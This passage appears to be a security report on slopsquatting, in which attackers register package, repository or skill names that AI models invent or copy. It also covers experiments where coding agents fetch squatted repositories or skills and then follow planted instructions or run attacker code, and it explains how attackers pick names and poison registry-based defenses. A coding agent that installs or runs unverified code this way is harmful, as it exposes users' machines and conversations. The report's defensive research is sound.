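The best-known evidence that people install hallucinated packages comes from Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The AI company Hugging Face does make a tool with that name, but developers get it by installing `huggingface_hub`. Nobody had registered a package called `huggingface-cli`.

Lanyado published an empty package under the name `huggingface-cli`. Security companies automatically download new packages to scan them, so he also published a package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from scanners. He reported that `huggingface-cli` had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads within three months. MITRE's ATLAS catalog records this case.

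His post doesn't give the download count for the nonsense package or explain how he calculated the number of authentic downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 and notes that their cause is unclear.

Even 15,000 downloads is a lot for an empty package, but far fewer people may have installed it. A build server that reinstalls its packages for every test could produce hundreds of downloads from a single wrong line. Some people may have guessed the package name from the name of the tool, and others may have copied it from documentation. Lanyado found the wrong install command in the README of a repository for Alibaba's research.

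An attacker wouldn't care which of these explanations was right, because a malicious package would have reached the same machines. But it matters a lot for a bug bounty report, because a company could reasonably answer that its model was only one of several places where people found the wrong name.

### One mistake in 237 repositories

A more recent case has a much clearer origin. In January 2026, Eriksen described registering the npm package name `react-codeshift` in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. No package had ever existed under that name, although 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for people or AI agents to run it. The name combines two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

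Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, traced the name to a single update to one repository on October 17, 2025. The update added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two of them contained the invented name. Other people then copied the files. About 100 of the repositories were simple copies of the original, one user put the skill into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese.

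The skills used npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. If the package isn't already on the computer, npx asks for permission first. After Eriksen published an empty package under the name, it had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. According to Eriksen, packages that nobody wants usually get 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and registry copies on the first day and none afterwards. Eriksen therefore concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the skills.

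That conclusion is plausible, but the statistics don't show who ran the command, and a few of the downloads could have come from people. This package also averaged only two or three downloads a day, while Lanyado's averaged over 300 by his own count. None of the 237 repositories was a major project, and nobody was harmed.

The case also shows that an attacker may not need a model to repeat a mistake. One mistake in a file was enough, because people copied the file. Eriksen found the name by searching public code for npx commands and checking whether the packages existed, rather than by questioning models. An attacker could do the same, and would know from the start that people or agents might be running the command.

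### Attacks that security companies call slopsquatting

Several malware campaigns have been linked to slopsquatting, mostly on weak evidence. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 total downloads, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages looked harmless, but they made npm fetch more code from the attacker's server during installation. Koi said the attacker had chosen names that AI assistants hallucinate, such as `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`.

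Koi said that developers had added the packages to their projects on the advice of AI, but it didn't show any model recommending one of these names or give evidence of where the advice came from. People could easily make the same mistake without a model, because users of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, usually leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix when they list a plugin in its settings.

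In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found another 88 packages from the same source. They also called the campaign slopsquatting, but said some of the names were chosen in the hope that developers would forget a prefix. Others imitated a company's private packages, which looks more like dependency confusion.

The campaign may have been an attempt to earn bug bounties. After the report came out, the person behind the packages told Misal and Raj that the purpose was to show companies that their build systems were vulnerable and to gather evidence for disclosure or bounty reports. Misal and Raj wrote that no passwords or other secrets appeared to have left the affected machines. They still criticized the methods, because the packages collected far more information than a test required and contained no sign that they were research, and the person behind them kept switching accounts.

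New packages continued to appear after that conversation. Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* describes 33 more, the latest from April 26, 2026. Their code deleted itself after running, and the server blocked visitors who seemed to be investigating it, which is hard to reconcile with honest research. Mend.io calls the code a credential harvester, but the excerpts in its report collect email addresses and details about the machine, not passwords. The most popular of the 33 had 511 downloads.

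Another campaign, in August 2026, was certainly malicious. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes software that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The software ran when a program loaded the package, so npm's new block on installation scripts wouldn't have stopped it. Despite the title, the article says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* favors random generation, because the attacker apparently produced the names automatically by combining a few recurring terms with other words.

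Durnas wrote *What is Slopsquatting* for Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages. Durnas thinks attackers are already slopsquatting but admits that the company can't prove why they choose particular names. The package `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests AI recommendations as one cause, along with old documentation and projects that already listed the package.

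*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports one near miss, in which a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn after an attacker had registered the name and uploaded malware. The engineer saw that the package's repository was only a few days old and did not install the package. If this is accurate, every stage of the attack worked except the installation. But Churchill works for another company and was retelling the story, so it is an anecdote until someone publishes the package name or other evidence.

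| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Was the package malicious? | Did a model's mistake lead to an installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado's test | Yes | No | Probably, but nobody knows how often |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | No | Probably, through copied skills |
| The npm malware in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven | No evidence | It secretly collected data; the motive is disputed | Koi Security says so, without evidence |
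| August 2026 npm campaign | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| Softjourn | Yes, by a secondhand account | Yes, by the same account | No, the engineer stopped |

No case in the table combines an invented name, real malware and a confirmed installation. Such attacks may have happened unnoticed. People whose passwords are stolen often don't find out which package was responsible, and those who do may no longer have the chat in which a model recommended it.

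### A rough estimate of the odds

Churilov's figures can give a rough idea of how often a model's answer leads toward a package that someone later registers. The calculation here is only an illustration and doesn't come from his paper. It starts with Claude Haiku 4.5, which invented at least one package name in 2.34% of its answers, and assumes that each of those answers has the average chance of containing a name that someone registered within about six months:

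0.0234 × (25 ÷ 2,282) ≈ 0.000256, or about one answer in 3,900

Only one of the 25 packages contained known malware:

0.0234 × (1 ÷ 2,282) ≈ 0.0000103, or about one answer in 98,000

If a product gave a million answers like these every day, about ten of them would name the malicious package. Nobody knows what share of the people who saw the name would install it.

The malware estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single package. One observed case is compatible with a true average from almost zero to between five and six. If all 22 packages that Churilov didn't inspect were malicious too, the odds would be about one in 4,200. The choice of model matters much less. Across the rates for his five models, the odds of a later-registered name range from about one in 2,700 to one in 4,200.

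The calculation also treats all invented names as equally common, but an attacker can choose the ones that come up repeatedly. The 88 PyPI names that all five models invented appeared about 28 times each. If an attacker could register 30 of them, in line with the share that PyPI reported as open, and these were as common as the others, the attacker's packages would appear about 850 times in Churilov's 199,840 answers, or once in every 235. That is more than 16 times as often as the average suggests.

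Nobody seems to have done this with the names in Churilov's study. Of the 25 registered names, 24 were outside the group that all five models had invented, and the other led to an empty package. PyPI may also have already blocked the most common names, which would make the assumption about those 30 names too generous.

Odds per answer also don't account for copying. A single answer containing `react-codeshift` ended up in 237 repositories. A mistake in a widely copied file can reach far more people than the one who asked the question.

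### What registries' logs could show

Better data would have to come from the registries and the AI companies. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation told the technology site The Register that counting installation attempts caused by hallucinations is "difficult, and likely impossible" unless AI companies become more open, according to an excerpt in Conffab's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025). A registry can record that someone requested a package, but not whether the name came from a chatbot, a README or the person's memory.

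Registries could still use their logs of failed requests to count how often people request names that models invent, and compare this with requests for equally plausible names that no model has produced. If the invented names received many more requests, models would be a likely cause. A sudden rise in requests for a particular name just after the release of a model that often invents it would be stronger evidence.

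Failed requests also have other causes. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen followed the official instructions for the database tool MikroORM and got an error because the package they named didn't exist. Misconfigured company computers request private packages from public registries. Research on hallucinations adds to the logs too. To check his list in November 2026, Churilov sent 14,821 requests to the registries and a related database, most of them about packages that didn't exist.

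AI companies have some of the missing information. When an agent runs on a company's own servers, the company can record the package name the model produced and the install command that followed, so it could count failed installations directly. It can't do this when someone copies a command from a chatbot into their own terminal, but it could tell a registry which invented names its model produced most often each day. The registry could then check whether failed requests for those names rose and fell at the same time.

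A registry's logs of failed requests would also help attackers choose names, so the registry could publish totals and keep the names private. Once someone registers a name, the logs stop being useful for that name because the same requests then succeed and show up as ordinary downloads.

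## What changes when an AI agent fetches and installs by itself

A developer who gets an install command from a chatbot can decide not to run it, as the engineer at Softjourn reportedly did. A coding agent can choose the package name and run the command itself, so it is harder to argue that the user decided to install the software.

The most detailed evidence comes from the HalluSquatting experiments by Spira and colleagues, which used repositories and skills instead of packages. The difference matters because copying a repository doesn't normally run any code.

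### Guessing who owns a project

A GitHub repository's full name combines the owner's username and the project name. Developers tend to remember only the project name, so when they ask an agent to clone (copy) the repository, they leave it to work out the owner. The owner is often a person whose username has nothing to do with the project.

Spira and colleagues first tested six models without agent software: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They asked each model for a command to clone a named project. Ten were 2025 projects on GitHub's trending list, and five were famous projects from 2013 to 2018. Each model answered 100 times per project, for 9,000 answers in total.

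The models got the repository wrong in 92.4% of cases for the recent projects and 0.9% for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right answer. Opus 4.5 did best on the recent projects but was still wrong 72.3% of the time.

Many of these errors are useless to an attacker. Of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, 1,602 (27%) named a nonexistent account that an attacker could register. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58%, depending on the project. Most of the other wrong answers named a real but unrelated account, and some contained a placeholder such as "username". If the unrelated account has a project with a similar name, the user gets the wrong code, but an attacker can't take over the account.

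Models from all three companies often guessed that the owner's account had the same name as the project. An attacker can make the same guess without querying a model. By contrast, most of the Python package names in the 2024 study were hard to guess.

To find names that would work across models, the researchers calculated each name's share of a model's answers and averaged the shares:

score = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (times model *m* gave the name ÷ *K*)

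Here *M* is the number of models and *K* is the number of answers from each. If one model gives a name in 80% of its answers and another gives it in 20%, the name scores 50% across the two. For five of the ten recent projects, an outsider could register the name with the highest score. The highest-scoring of these names scored 35%. For the other five, a registrable name appeared further down the top ten.

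### Why new projects cause most of the errors

A model learns who owns a project from its training data. If the project is newer than that data, the model has to guess the owner from the project's name. Opus 4.5 was always right about the owners of two of the recent projects, from January and February 2025, and always wrong about most of the later ones. Models were sometimes right about one project from the second half of 2025, possibly because its name resembled those of the owner's other projects.

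However, the old projects were much more famous. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. Each old project had more than 180,000 stars, while the recent ones had about 8,000 to 51,000. The 0.9% error rate therefore applies to some of the best-known projects on GitHub. Models might do much worse with an old project that few people discuss, but the study didn't include any.

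Trending projects are useful to attackers because many people request them just when models have the least training data about them. A newer model will be trained on more of the projects from 2025, but the same problem will arise with projects that become popular after its training ends.

This also helps explain why the error rate is so much higher than the 4% to 5% that Churilov found for package references. A model recommending a package can usually choose one it knows well. Here the user has already chosen the project, and the model has to supply a particular fact it may never have seen.

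### Searching before cloning

An agent with web access can look up the owner. Spira and colleagues measured how much this helped in Cursor CLI, the terminal version of Cursor, using three models, several wordings and five recent projects. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable repository name.

| What the agent did first | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searched the web | 877 | 62 | 93.4% |
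| Did not search | 4 | 438 | 0.9% |

The agents chose when to search, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. But a model is unlikely to know the owner of a project that didn't exist during its training, so the search is the obvious explanation for the difference. The 99.1% error rate without a search wouldn't apply to famous old projects, which the models knew from memory. The 93.4% figure may also be optimistic, because the researchers hadn't registered any fake copies for these searches to find.

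Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only 74 of 500 attempts to clone the ten recent projects, and it found the right project in 53 of those 74. In the other 426 attempts, it never found the right project. It chose a name that anyone could register in 130 of them, chose somebody else's real repository in 97, and produced no usable command in the rest.

Cursor CLI did much better with the same request. Four of its six models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and were wrong only 1.5% to 8% of the time. Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is the critical variable. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because Cursor CLI ran newer Gemini models than Gemini CLI did.

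A smaller test better isolates the application's effect. The researchers ran two versions of Cursor CLI with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and asked for the same project. The January 2026 version chose the wrong repository in 65% to 75% of runs. With a plain request to clone the project, the April version searched in 95% of runs and chose the wrong repository in only 5.6% of its valid answers. Each figure comes from about 20 runs, but the difference is large.

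The model still matters, as a comparison of two Claude models in Cursor CLI shows. Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of its runs on recent projects, and none of its 155 valid answers was wrong. Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31%. It was right whenever it searched and wrong whenever it didn't, and its average error rate was 71.5%. A user could switch between these models without knowing that one was much more likely to fetch a stranger's repository.

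The wording of the request mattered almost as much. These are averages across five projects, with 100 runs for each wording and model:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Sonnet 4.5 searched | Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "clone" and the project's name | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" and the name | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone" and the name | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

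With Gemini 3 Flash, a careful user who asked for a command so they could read it before running it was far more likely to get the wrong repository than a user who told the agent to clone the project.

These differences also make a bug report harder to check. If a researcher reports the 98% error rate and an analyst tests the same product with a shorter request, the analyst may conclude that the problem hardly exists.

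### From fetching to running

Spira and colleagues tested the complete attack on six coding assistants, using one trending project. They measured how often each assistant fetched the fake repository and how often it then did what the attacker wanted, and multiplied the two to get the overall success rate. Cursor with Sonnet 4.5 fetched the fake repository in 7 of 20 trials and ran the attacker's code in 5 of those 7, so its overall rate was 5/20, or 25%.

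| Assistant | Fetched the fake | Then ran the attacker's code | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |

The paper gives Cline's second figure as 9 of 20, but the overall rate of 45% makes sense only if the attack worked in 9 of the 11 trials where Cline fetched the fake.

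Copilot Chat and Cursor CLI ran the attacker's code at similar overall rates. Copilot Chat usually didn't fetch the fake repository, but whenever it did, it ran the code. Cursor CLI fetched the fake repository in most trials but ran the code in only about a third of those.

Each assistant had 20 trials, too few to rank them with confidence. The true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47% for an assistant with a result of 25%, and from about 43% to 82% for Windsurf, whose result was 65%. The assistants also used different models, and AI companies have since released newer ones, so the table doesn't show which product is safest now.

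The project was also an unusually good target. When the researchers tested six models directly, its most common invented name scored 57%, while the best registrable name in each of the other ten projects scored at most 35%. An attacker could look for similar targets, but the success rates would probably be lower for a typical trending project.

### How much the user still decides

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the fake project's instructions and acted on them without another message from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an ordinary follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project, so Windsurf's 65% depends on the user sending one. But that user would believe the project was genuine and would not have knowingly agreed to run a stranger's code.

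Many agents can ask for approval before running a command. Spira and colleagues ran most of their tests of Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI in a mode that skips this step, so the results show what the agents would do if nobody checked their commands.

An attentive user might catch some of the mistakes, but someone who didn't know the owner's name when they made the request has little to compare the address with. A fake account with the same name as the project may look more official than the real owner's personal account. The study didn't include any users, so we can't tell from it how many people would have noticed.

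In the Aikido post about the invented package `react-codeshift`, Eriksen wrote that most people just press "y" when npx asks for permission to download a package. Eriksen gives no data for this, but the claim is plausible for people who see the same question many times a day.

Human checks were never very strong, and an agent can do better by looking up a package's owner every time, as Opus 4.5 came close to doing. The danger is greatest when an application removes the human check and the agent doesn't check either.

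A company can still say that the user chose the agent and gave it permission to run commands. The user did make that choice, but perhaps weeks earlier, and deciding to trust the agent tells us little about whether the user would have accepted this particular repository.

### Skills with two names

The results for skills were worse. OpenClaw and similar assistants install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a readable title and a separate identifier that the software uses. When a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to find the identifier.

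Spira and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes dropped a word from the title. In other cases, the real identifier looked nothing like the title, and the assistant made up one that resembled it. A user could copy a title exactly from ClawHub's own page and still get the wrong skill.

A dropped word led four models to choose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 requests for ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose it in all ten trials. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in eight and picked a different existing skill in the other two.

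The researchers then tried 14 skills with Sonnet 4.6, and 127 of 140 requests led to an unregistered identifier. They had chosen skills whose names made these two errors likely, so this 91% rate doesn't apply to all skill installations. The problem also occurred in other software, where 85 of 90 requests for three of the skills failed in the same way across OpenClaw and two related assistants, all running Sonnet 4.6.

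Spira and colleagues trace the dropped word, which age doesn't explain, to ClawHub's own installation guide. The assistant reads this guide with every request, and the word appears in it so often that the model seems to treat it as filler. When the researchers asked six models for an installation command without the guide, none of them dropped the word, although some invented other packages or download addresses. So the guide's writers contributed to the error, even though the model produced the wrong name.

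Search was also less reliable for skills than for repositories. Three of the skills had Chinese documentation and didn't appear in the top ten results when the researchers searched ClawHub for their English titles. The researchers' squatted versions came first, with scores more than twice those of the runners-up.

Once an assistant had installed a malicious skill, the attack nearly always worked when the user asked the assistant to use it. A version that leaked the conversation succeeded in every trial. A version that gave the attacker control of the terminal succeeded in all ten trials for four of the five combinations of assistant and model. The exception was OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, which inspected the skill's code before running it and sometimes refused, so the attack succeeded in four of ten trials.

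Including the chance of fetching the fake skill, the overall success rates were 96% for leaking the conversation and 84% for taking over the terminal. The researchers calculated these rates by multiplying separate measurements of the two stages, not by counting complete attacks. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%.

Spira and colleagues didn't test ClawHub's security checks, but they doubt the checks would always work and point out that Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills on the marketplace.

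### Hallucination or prompt injection

In HalluSquatting, the assistant first fetches the wrong thing, then follows the attacker's instructions or runs the attacker's code. A bounty analyst can classify the report by either failure. Cursor rejected the report under a rule about prompt injection, while Anthropic cited its exclusion for hallucinations.

A researcher has good reason to emphasize prompt injection, since the policies that Piao and colleagues examined put it in scope far more often than they do hallucinations. Describing the attack as prompt injection is also fair, because the same instructions might have worked if the agent had found them on a web page or in an email.

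But not every version of the attack is prompt injection. In one of the repository tests, the malicious code looked like part of the project's normal setup. The instructions contained nothing aimed specifically at an AI, so a human developer might have followed them too. It would be odd to fault an agent for reading setup instructions, since that is part of its job.

A squatted package can infect the user's computer even if the agent never reads any instructions, so the attack could still succeed against an agent that is completely immune to prompt injection.

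For this reason, the percentages from the HalluSquatting tests don't apply to packages. Agents would probably choose an invented package less often than they chose an invented repository owner, because models get most package names right. But once an agent installed the package, the attacker's code would probably run more often, unless a sandbox or npm's new block on installation scripts stopped it.

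### When the bad name comes from a website

In August 2026, another experiment showed that an agent can install a squatted package without inventing the package's name. Researchers at Pandex looked at llms.txt files, which some websites publish for AI systems to read. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, describes the format as a short summary of a site with links to its most important pages. On a software company's site, the file may also contain installation commands.

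The researchers examined 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of them, about 2%, the files pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 bad references. The packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI and npm. TechRadar reports that the researchers checked 8,265 files, while Tom's Hardware reports 8,565.

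Pandex registered some of the names and published packages that contacted its server when installed. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reports that a Fortune 500 company's machines made contact within an hour and that "a few dozen more" followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The researchers also found that somebody had already registered one name from these files and published malware under it.

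The four-minute figure is weak evidence by itself, because the first contact may have come from a security company's scanner. The contacts from inside large companies are more worrying, especially if Pandex correctly identified the agents that made them.

The agents in this experiment copied the names correctly from documents the companies had published, so the mistakes were there before the agents read them. TechRadar lists several ways the names could have got there, including typing mistakes, packages that had changed their names, and documentation that a model had hallucinated. A model may therefore have invented some of the names, as happened with `react-codeshift`.

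An exclusion for hallucinations doesn't fit this case. The company that owns the website has an obvious error to correct, and its bounty program might accept the report, as X's might under its rule on dead links. The agent's maker could say that its product followed the official instructions, and that a human developer would probably have done the same.

Yet from the user's side, the attack is almost identical to slopsquatting. An agent found a name, didn't check who controlled it, and installed whatever was there. A bounty rule that covers agents acting on unchecked names would therefore have to include names from documentation as well as names from a model's memory.

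It isn't clear how many agents read these files. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* found very little traffic to them. According to Common Crawl, about 28% of the sites in that study had such a file, so only about 1,150 of some 38,000 files were read at all. Common Crawl also cites a two-month check of one site's logs, which found no visits to the file from several major AI companies' crawlers. But those crawlers mostly collect pages for the companies, and a coding agent looking up installation instructions may not appear in the logs under the same name. Pandex also concentrated on large companies, and agents probably consult their documentation more often than an average website's.

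## Who can stop the attack: the model maker, the application or the registry

When Spira and colleagues reported HalluSquatting, several organizations replied that the problem was someone else's responsibility. A company has good reason to turn down a report about something it can't fix, so it matters what each organization could do.

### Retraining the model

A model's maker can train it to invent fewer package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* describes one such method, adaptive unlearning. It starts with 20 programming questions that had led the model to name at least one real and one invented package.

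1. The model answers each question several times. It also lists the packages its code needs and others that might help.
2. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list and marks it as real or invented.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
4. The model trains on the same answers many times before it writes new ones. With a single pass, the rate of invented names stayed at 13.8%. With 14 passes, it fell to 4.0%.
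5. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

The third step minimizes a weighted sum:

1.00 × *L*(real names) + 1.25 × *L*(invented names) + 1.00 × *L*(everything else)

The first and last terms shrink as the model gives the existing text a higher probability. The middle term shrinks as the model becomes less likely than the original to produce the invented names. An early version left out the last term, and the model became much worse at coding.

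DeepSeek-Coder 7B's rate of invented package names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and its average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. A 16-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

Each of the 40 test questions was a rewording of one of the 20 training questions, so the results show that the training works when someone phrases a question differently, but not that it works for new tasks. The researchers tested only Python and couldn't afford to retrain a frontier model this way.

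A large AI company could afford it, but couldn't promise that a particular name would never come back, and would protect only its own users.

### Blocking names as the model writes them

A stricter method limits what the model can write without changing the model itself. Language models write in small pieces called tokens and give every possible next token a score. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used a list of 706,618 PyPI names to filter the possible next tokens whenever a model wrote a `pip install` command.

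Suppose the list contained only `requests` and `requests-oauthlib`, and the model had written `pip install requests-`. The only valid ending is `oauthlib`, so PackMonitor rules out every token that doesn't continue that word. The model can finish a package name only where a name on the list ends. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *s* is a token's score, the probability of an allowed token *v* becomes:

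*P*(*v*) = exp(*s*(*v*)) ÷ Σ exp(*s*(*u*)), summed over all *u* in *A*

Every other token gets a probability of zero.

Invented packages appeared in 1.8% to 11.6% of answers from five small open models without the filter, and in none with it. The filter made answers take 7% to 28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, didn't change, presumably because those problems rarely call for an install command. By contrast, when Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-Coder in the 2024 study, its HumanEval score dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%.

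The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter allows only names on the list, and an invented name is by definition one that isn't on it. If the model starts to write an invented name, the filter pushes it toward a real name with the same beginning, which may be the wrong package for the job. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the model ended up with the wrong package this way.

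The filter also covers only `pip install` commands in a chat, not import lines or the files where projects list their packages. The researchers haven't tested it with coding agents. Using it requires access to the token scores, which the company running the model has but an application maker that rents the model may not.

### Retrieval and other ways of steering the answer

Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses that work while a model is answering and need no retraining. The most effective on average was retrieval, which searches a registry for packages that match the request and adds five of them to the prompt. Averaged over eight small models and four languages, it lowered the rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%. The results by language were very uneven:

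| Language | Average rate with no defense | Average rate with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm search index or settings, so a company would need to test its own retrieval setup in every language it supports.

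Asking a model to review and correct its own answer lowered the average to 25.6%, as did always choosing the most probable token. But always choosing that token also makes a model repeat its answers, so it could reduce the number of invented names while making the remaining ones easier for an attacker to predict. Another method, DoLa, which compares the scores from different layers of the model, raised the average to 38.0%.

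None of the defenses worked well when the prompt itself contained a fabricated package name. Retrieval or self-review usually did best, but in Ruby at least 55% of the packages each model named were still invented, whichever defense it used.

An application can also use a second model as a backup. When Llama 3.1 8B kept recommending packages that their checking tool flagged, Raj and Sahu tried a larger Llama model. It produced an acceptable answer in only 14 of 85 cases, and it often failed because it invented the same names. A model from another company might do better, but they didn't test one.

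### Checking the name before installing it

An application can look up a package before installing it, whichever model supplied the name. Checking only that the package exists does almost nothing to stop slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered a package under that name.

Tests of such checks can easily hide this weakness. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, point out that researchers usually define a hallucinated package as one missing from the registry. A check that looks for missing packages then gets a perfect score by definition, but that score doesn't measure how well it detects squatted packages.

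A real but wrong package, such as `tabula`, passes too, even though no attacker is involved.

Better checks use the package's history. Hillah and colleagues flagged packages that had first appeared within the previous 180 days and had only one release, no named author or almost no description. They tested this on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. Checking only for names missing from the registry produced 225 flags, about 215 of them correct. The new rules added ten flags, none of which were hallucinations by the study's definition, so the share of correct flags fell from 95.6% to 91.5%.

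All ten new flags were for two real packages, and the researchers didn't conclude that either was malicious. The prompts had asked for these packages by name, so the models hadn't invented them. The test therefore shows that the rules can flag recently published packages with sparse records, but not that they can detect squatted ones.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten facts about each package. Two of them, the number of maintainers and whether the page links to GitHub, supplied 82% of the signal, and a handwritten rule using only those two worked about as well. But PyPI's public data usually shows no maintainers even for established projects, and a new package may not have a GitHub link yet. The flagged packages included `taskgraph`, a real Mozilla project.

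Attackers can also fake some of these signals. They can add a GitHub link or an author's name in a minute, and they can publish extra releases. Age is harder to fake, but an attacker can register a name and wait, since the model may keep generating it for months. A minimum age still helps if it gives someone time to find the malware before the first installation.

A minimum download count would protect the first users from a squatted package better than later ones. Once many people have installed the package, it looks popular, as Lanyado's empty package did.

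A more useful check is whether the package belongs to the project the user wants. A link from the package to the project proves little, because the package's publisher wrote it. A link from the project to the package, such as an install command in the project's official documentation, is much better evidence. Searching first helped agents find the right repositories for the same reason. But documentation can contain bad names too, and if the model made up the idea of the package, there is no official project to consult.

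False alarms matter because malicious packages are rare. Suppose a check catches every squatted package and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The earlier rough estimate was one known malicious package per 98,000 answers. If each answer names one package, users would see about 980 false alarms for every correct warning, and many would soon approve installations without reading the warnings.

An application can avoid most of this guesswork by installing only packages on an approved list. An attacker can register a name on PyPI but can't add it to a company's own list. But somebody has to review each new package and everything it depends on. A bank might accept that work, but an agent sold to the general public would be much less useful if it could install only a few thousand packages.

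### What registries can block

A registry can protect the users of every model at once by refusing to let anyone register a hallucinated name. PyPI could do this for the 41 names on Churilov's list that its existing rules did not block.

Registries could also reserve likely aliases for the owners of real packages. Import names that differ from the package's name, like the 26 that Churilov removed from his list, are obvious candidates. If PyPI had reserved `huggingface-cli` for Hugging Face, Lanyado couldn't have published a test package under that name.

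Filters for similar names would catch some of the rest. The 54 shared names that were one character away from a registered package accounted for 58% of references to the shared names. A looser filter that allowed two changes would match 81 of the 104 names, but Churilov notes that a match at this distance means little because millions of packages are already registered. Such a filter would also reject many honest developers' packages. Registries can avoid this by comparing new names only with popular packages, but then they miss more invented names.

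The placeholders that npm leaves after removing malware prevent a second attack under the same name, but not the first.

Scanning a package's behavior can help when nothing about its name is suspicious. OSCAR, described in *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024), runs packages in a sandbox and watches what they do. Ant Group, a financial technology company, used it on its private copies of npm and PyPI and found 10,404 malicious npm packages and 1,235 malicious PyPI packages in 18 months. *ConfuGuard*, built by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast starts from similar names but uses other information about each package to reduce false alarms. It found 301 confirmed attacks in its first three months of use and took an average of 6.8 seconds per package.

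Ant Group's experience also shows that a company can scan packages itself instead of waiting for the public registries to do it. Its developers can then install from a private copy that the company has checked. Attackers may still get past the scanner, but the check applies whether a person or a model chose the package name.

The registries have a reasonable case for not doing more about hallucinated names. Free registration lets new developers publish without asking permission, and a plausible name invented by a model may also be a good name for an honest project. About half of Churilov's shared names aren't within one character of any existing package's name, so they have no obvious owner for the registry to protect. Reserving them all would take useful names away from developers because of other companies' errors, and models would still invent more.

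Even if AI companies sent the registries the names their models invent most often, the registries would still have to decide which to reserve.

### When the attacker registers first

Many of these defenses use the registry to check which packages are real, and an attacker can exploit this. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls the problem oracle poisoning because the registry acts as the oracle, the source the training program uses to determine which answers are correct.

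If a model often invents a certain package name, and an attacker registers it before the company downloads PyPI's list for unlearning, the program will find the name on the list and mark it as real. Training will then make the model recommend the attacker's package more often rather than less, and nothing in the process will alert the company.

PackMonitor has a similar weakness if the attacker's package gets onto its list. Suppose a model would write the right name 50% of the time, an unregistered name 30% and the attacker's name 20%, and that the three names start with different tokens. The filter blocks the unregistered name and divides its 30% between the other two in proportion to their shares. The attacker's share rises to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%, so more users get the malware even though every name the model writes is now on the list.

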